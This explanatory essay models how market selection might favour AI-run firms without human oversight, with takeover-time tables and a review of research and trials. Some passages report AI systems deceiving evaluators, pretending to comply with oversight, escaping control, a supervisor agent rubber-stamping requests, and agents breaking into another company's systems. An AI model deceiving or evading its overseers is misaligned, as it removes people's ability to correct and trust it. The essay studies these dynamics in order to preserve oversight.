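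The algebra shows that a large cost advantage leads to a fast takeover if growth depends on cost. But the variance stays small while autonomous firms are rare, so the takeover starts slowly. There is little evidence so far on whether removing human control lowers costs much.

### Who makes the argument

An early version appears in Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). In a fictional scenario, people check the output of AI systems carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks "in the name of efficiency", and those that refuse lose out to rivals. Hendrycks cites Fisher's theorem, but only to argue that a varied population of AI systems adapts faster. He argues that AI systems will vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, which is enough for selection to occur but doesn't determine its speed.

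In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to firms. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a "significant competitive disadvantage", and give reasons why it might grow. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, which attracts investors. Human labour is subject to taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. And once firms expect to automate a task, they stop training people to do it.

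Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying that work depends on human time. AI can therefore do a growing range of tasks that nobody can afford to check, and using unchecked AI becomes "privately rational" for a firm even when it is bad for everyone else. Automation also removes the junior jobs in which future checkers would have trained.

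*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models automation in general and states that "No firm can afford to be the one that holds back". In the model, each firm that replaces workers also removes some of the demand that all firms depend on, and the problem is worst in industries with many small competitors. Every manager chooses to automate. The firms are identical, so the variance among them is zero and market selection plays no part.

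*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters for the speed of selection because a takeover requires a lasting cost advantage.

### Takeover times for different cost advantages

Suppose supervised firms have a unit cost of 100 dollars and f is 0.01, as in the three-firm example. Each dollar of cost advantage then adds one percentage point a year to the fitness gap. The time autonomous firms need to grow from 1 percent of the market to half is 4.6 divided by the gap.

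| Cost advantage of autonomous firms | Fitness gap per year | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% | Yearly fall in mean cost at a 1% share | Yearly fall in mean cost at a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | 24 | 46 | 68 | $0.01 | $0.25 |
| $25 | 25% | 10 | 18 | 27 | $0.06 | $1.56 |
| $50 | 50% | 5 | 9 | 14 | $0.25 | $6.25 |

Even with a cost advantage of 50 dollars, the variance of cost is only about 25 when autonomous firms have 1 percent of the market, less than half the variance of 61 in the three-firm example. Supervised firms would then be losing half a percentage point of the market a year, rising to 12.5 points a year nine years later.

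Supervised firms might give up sooner than the table implies. If demand doesn't grow, the price equals mean cost. Once autonomous firms with a 50-dollar cost advantage have a tenth of the market, the price is 95 dollars and supervised firms lose 5 dollars on every unit. Under the growth rule they shrink by 5 percent a year, but real owners might close the firm or change how they run it.

However, an f of 0.01 is high compared with the weak responses that most studies of firms have found. If growth responded a tenth as strongly, the 9 years would become 92 and the 46 would become 460.

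### What would shorten or lengthen the takeover

The next table changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Years from 1% to 50%, advantage of $10 | Years from 1% to 50%, advantage of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 46 | 9.2 |
| Growth responds twice as strongly to cost | 23 | 4.6 |
| Supervised firms with 5% of supervised output switch each year | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Autonomous firms can grow at most 20 points a year faster | 46 | 23 |
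| Customers pay autonomous firms $5 less per unit | 92 | 10 |
| The advantage shrinks by 10% a year | Never | 25 |

Growth would respond more strongly to cost if investors financed autonomous firms instead of leaving them to expand out of their own profits, or if these firms needed less capital per unit of output.

Switching makes the largest difference when the cost advantage is small. If managers of supervised firms hand control of 5 percent of supervised output to AI each year, autonomous firms reach half the market in 9 years with an advantage of only 10 dollars. With switching alone and no difference in growth, they would reach half the market in under 14 years. Fisher's principle leaves out such change within firms, so it can badly underestimate how fast human control disappears.

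Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove a related result for populations of AI agents. If agents only inherit their behaviour, adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare, but the starting share no longer determines the speed once agents also learn and pass on what they learned. The same happens with firms. Autonomous firms that start with a thousandth of the market and an advantage of 10 dollars need 69 years to reach half of it through growth alone. With switching at 5 percent a year, they need 9.2 years, hardly more than if they had started with a hundredth.

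A shortage of finance or computing capacity could slow the takeover, because it would limit autonomous firms' growth however large their cost advantage was. Customer distrust could also slow it. Distrustful customers might buy from an autonomous firm only at a discount, which would reduce its margin as much as an equal increase in cost. A 5-dollar discount cancels half of a 10-dollar cost advantage but only a tenth of a 50-dollar one.

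The advantage could also shrink as supervised firms find cheaper ways to use AI. If the advantage starts at 10 dollars and shrinks by 10 percent a year, autonomous firms never get beyond 2.7 percent of the market. If it starts at 50 dollars, they still reach half the market, but after 25 years instead of 9.

Long contracts would slow the shift to autonomous firms mainly in its later stages. Suppose customers sign five-year contracts and a fifth of these expire each year, so supervised firms can lose at most a fifth of their customers in a year. With a cost advantage of 50 dollars, this limit would have no effect until autonomous firms had 40 percent of the market, about eight years in. Autonomous firms would then reach 50 percent only about a month later than they would without the contracts, but 90 percent nearly four years later.

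### When AI systems design their own successors

These calculations treat an autonomous firm's unit cost as fixed. But a firm run by AI might let the AI design its own replacement, and the next year's cost would then depend on how good the new design is. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies this kind of process in a population of AI programs.

Harris begins with a standard biological model in which types reproduce at fixed rates and their offspring sometimes mutate. He uses it to derive Price's equation and then, for the case without mutation, the discrete-generation version of Fisher's theorem. Mutation adds a second term, which can outweigh the effect of selection.

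Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms with a growth factor of 1.5 and half from firms with a growth factor of 1.1. The mean is 1.3 and the variance is 0.04, so selection raises the mean by 0.04/1.3, or about 0.03. If the AI systems in the faster firms install successors that reduce those firms' growth factor to 1.2, this lowers the mean by about 0.17. The mean growth factor therefore falls from 1.3 to about 1.16, even though selection favoured the faster firms.

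In Harris's own model, each program designs new programs and no program recurs, so the population moves along the branches of an endless tree. Mean fitness need not rise. In the simplest counterexample, the tree has one branch, and every program designs a single, less fit successor. Selection has no variance to act on, and fitness can fall to zero.

A program's long-run success depends on how fast its whole line of descendants grows. If a program multiplies its numbers by 1.5 in one generation and its successors then only replace themselves, a line that grows by 10 percent every generation will overtake it in the fifth. Harris calls a line's long-run average growth factor its lineage exponent.

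He also proves that fitness does approach the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of copies like itself. He calls the second condition "η-locking". A weaker condition, that every program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees a minimum rate of long-run growth but does not make fitness converge. A firm can approximate η-locking by keeping a working version of its old system and going back to it when a new one fails. If autonomous firms do this, self-design is less likely to reverse their cost advantage.

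People in this model control each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants get, though they cannot choose what the program designs. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution favours both ability and deception. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Customers and lenders have a similar role in a market, and they too may reward a firm for looking reliable.

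### Evidence on AI, costs and profits

The best recent survey of companies gives little support for a cost advantage near 50 percent. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among large companies, 40 percent were using AI agents at scale, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet only 37 percent of respondents attributed any of their company's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. Only 6 percent both attributed at least 5 percent of profit to AI and called its value significant.

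In most business functions, most respondents who reported lower costs put the reduction at 10 percent or less, and no more than 7 percent in any function reported a reduction of 20 percent or more. A 10 percent saving in a function that accounts for a fifth of unit cost lowers a 100-dollar unit cost by 2 dollars. At an f of 0.01, firms with that advantage would take 230 years to grow from 1 percent of the market to half.

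The survey also asked companies to compare themselves with their own past, whereas selection depends on how they compare with rivals. If all the firms in an industry save 10 dollars a unit, mean cost falls by 10 dollars and the variance stays the same. Selection could act on the gap between the high performers and everyone else, but the survey doesn't show whether the high performers gain market share.

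Trials in which AI agents run whole businesses come closer to testing autonomy. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent ran a small office shop and lost money at first. After Anthropic gave it newer models, better tools and fixed procedures, weeks with a loss became rare. The agent still needed a lot of human help, both to stack shelves and to resolve problems with customers.

Later trials without that help went worse. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents thought up businesses and ran them in the real world. A same-day printing service for funeral programs made two sales and lost 503 dollars. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three leading models each started five businesses, with 1,000 dollars per business, and all 15 lost money. The model with the smallest average loss, 89 dollars, sold nothing. Few new businesses make a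 profit within 77 hours, so this result is weak evidence about costs in an established firm.

A café in Stockholm, managed by an AI agent and staffed by human baristas, has run for longer. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in about its first month the café took in 5,700 dollars and spent more than 16,000. The agent set up the electricity, found suppliers and obtained permits, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Seven months after it opened, the café was still losing money, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. The café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the fees for running the AI model were as high as the revenue.

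None of this evidence tests the premise directly. A direct test would compare similar firms that use the same AI, some with people approving its decisions and some without. The trial results also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's shop went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within months, so failures in 2026 don't rule out a large cost advantage a few years later.

### Using AI without giving up control

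The argument relies heavily on the assumption that the savings from AI come from removing people's control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways of keeping control. People "in the loop" approve each decision, people "on the loop" monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, and people "over the loop" set goals and review overall results. Approving each decision gives people the most control but is the slowest of the three.

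Suppose the unit costs of otherwise similar firms are as follows. The numbers are invented, but they show why the distinction matters.

| How the firm works | Unit cost | Yearly growth advantage of a firm with no human control | Years for firms with no human control to catch up from a 1:99 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | $100 | 45% | 10 |
| AI does the work, people approve each decision | $70 | 15% | 31 |
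| AI does the work, people handle exceptions | $58 | 3% | 153 |
| AI does the work, with no human control | $55 | 0 | n/a |

In this industry, AI saves up to 45 dollars a unit, but a firm can save 42 dollars and still have people step in when needed. Selection would quickly remove firms that use no AI. It would act against human control about a fifteenth as fast, because giving up that control saves 3 dollars more.

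Slow selection can still end in complete replacement. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) uses the replicator equation to compare people who use no AI, people who use it to complement their own skills, and people who use it to replace those skills. Both uses of AI beat using none, but the substitute strategy can spread among people who use the complement strategy. If firms behave the same way, those that drop human oversight will eventually replace the rest even if their advantage is small, unless oversight has benefits not included in unit cost.

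The cost of approval may also matter more. If AI makes the work cheaper but people take as long as before to check it, approving each decision still costs 15 dollars and the gap stays at 15 percent. If the AI makes more decisions per unit of output, people have more to approve and the gap widens. Catalini and colleagues worry about this situation.

For now, the companies that profit most from AI seem to have kept control over it. McKinsey's high performers were more than three times as likely as others to use agents at scale in most business functions. They were also more likely to have worked out how and when a person should check the output. This suggests that heavy use of AI and human checks can go together, but it doesn't prove that oversight made these companies profitable, because there were only 92 of them and they described themselves.

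### Losses that unit cost leaves out

Oversight is worth its cost if it prevents larger losses. In the office shop, the AI agent and the agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later. A staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The AI agent also offered someone a security guard job below California's minimum wage. Uncaught mistakes like these don't show up in a firm's unit cost until one leads to a lawsuit.

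A second AI system was cheaper than a person as the supervisor, but it did not work well. The chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and having the same blind spots. Fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, helped much more.

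Human checks can also fail. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, people who must approve a long stream of decisions tend to start approving them without scrutiny. The paper also cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. A firm whose reviewers fail in these ways pays for oversight but gets little protection from it.

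Rare, large failures can reverse the result of selection, especially if they hit all autonomous firms together. Suppose a cost advantage of 10 dollars lets autonomous firms grow 10 percent a year faster than supervised firms, but each autonomous firm has a 5 percent chance each year of a failure that destroys nine-tenths of its capacity. If there are many such firms and they fail independently, the failures reduce their combined growth by about 4.6 percentage points a year. They still gain on supervised firms at 5.4 percent a year, but they reach half the market after 85 years instead of 46.

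If the firms all run on the same AI model, a single fault can hit all of them in the same year and cut their combined output to a tenth. The long-run growth rate depends on the average logarithm of growth, so these failures subtract 11.5 percentage points a year (5 percent of ln(0.1)). The gap becomes 10 − 11.5 = −1.5 percent, so autonomous firms grow more slowly than their rivals in the long run, although their average loss per year is the same as before. With an advantage of 50 dollars, the gap would still be 38.5 percent a year, and autonomous firms would outgrow their rivals despite the failures.

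*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models shared failures of this kind. In one part of the model, people either keep the ability to work without AI, which lowers their reproduction by a certain fraction, or rely on AI and leave no offspring in a generation when it fails. Long-run growth is highest when the share who stay independent equals the chance of failure divided by that fraction. If independence lowers reproduction by 10 percent, the best share is half when AI fails in 5 percent of generations and a tenth when it fails in 1 percent.

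The same logic applies to firms. The rarer failures are, the less selection favors firms that prepare for them, however severe the failures are. Autonomous firms can also look safe for a long time. With a 5 percent yearly chance of a shared failure, there is a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one, during which supervised firms steadily lose market share.

Other losses fall on people outside the firm. Lo and Zhao cite an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 during which about 700 AI agents took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Damage to outsiders doesn't slow a firm's growth unless someone makes the firm pay for it.

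### How rules can reverse the gap

Laws on liability, insurance and licensing change firms' growth rates directly, so they are part of what Fisher called the environment. A variance measured before such a law takes effect is a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

Suppose every firm makes 100,000 units a year and has 5 million dollars of capital. An autonomous firm has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that costs outsiders 75 million dollars. Human approval reduces the chance to 0.2 percent and adds 10 dollars to unit cost.

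| Rule | Cost per unit, autonomous firm | Cost per unit, supervised firm | Growth advantage of autonomous firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms don't pay for accidents | $90.00 | $100.00 | +10% |
| Firms are liable but need no insurance | $91.00 | $100.10 | +9.1% |
| Firms are liable and must insure in full | $105.00 | $101.50 | −3.5% |

Liability alone changes little, because a firm that goes bankrupt loses only its 5 million dollars of capital, however much damage it did. Compulsory insurance makes firms pay for the risk of a rare disaster through a yearly premium. If insurers charge exactly the expected loss, the premium is 15 dollars a unit for the autonomous firm and 1.50 for the supervised one. This reverses the direction of selection, but it would not do so if the autonomous firm's cost advantage were 50 dollars. The gap in growth rates would then still be 36.5 percent a year, and the autonomous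 firm would take over in about 13 years instead of 9.

Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules of this kind so that reckless firms cannot outcompete careful ones. They also expect firms that can check and guarantee AI's work to have an advantage over firms that can only produce it. That advantage is more likely where customers can tell the difference or an insurer prices it.

A licensing requirement can have a more abrupt effect than insurance. If the law allows only firms with human oversight to sell in a market, an autonomous firm can sell nothing there, however low its costs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Such a rule protects human control only if regulators can distinguish real oversight from nominal oversight.

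Lo and Zhao show how a penalty can fail in this way. In their model, AI systems can comply with human wishes, ignore them, pretend to comply, or escape from human control. The table applies their numbers to firms under a rule that requires human control. Real control reduces a firm's growth factor by 10 percent, pretending reduces it by 15 percent, and moving out of the regulator's reach reduces it by 20 percent. Inspectors never catch the firms that pretend, and they misjudge one in ten of the others.

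| Penalty, as a share of the growth factor | Drops control openly | Keeps real control | Pretends to keep control | Moves out of reach | Fastest-growing kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Drops control |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Keeps control |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretends |

Firms with real control grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. With a lighter penalty, pretending to have control is worth the risk, and a heavier one makes real control unattractive too, because inspectors sometimes punish honest firms by mistake. If inspectors misjudged only one firm in fifty, any penalty above about 10 percent would favour real control. But no penalty would do so if pretending cost less than real control, as rubber-stamping may.

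Rules can also favour autonomous firms. Kulveit and colleagues observe that employers pay social security contributions for people and must follow minimum-wage and safety laws, while few equivalent costs apply to AI. If such costs accounted for 4 dollars of a 10-dollar advantage, equalising them across both kinds of firm would cut the gap to 6 percent a year and lengthen the takeover from 46 years to 77.

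If the government in the insurance example repealed the requirement, supervised firms would lose their protection and the gap would return from −3.5 percent to at least +9.1 percent. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from AI to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Autonomous firms that produce half of an industry's output could spend far more on this than firms that produce a hundredth of it, so rules that reverse the gap are probably easier to pass while autonomous firms are still small.
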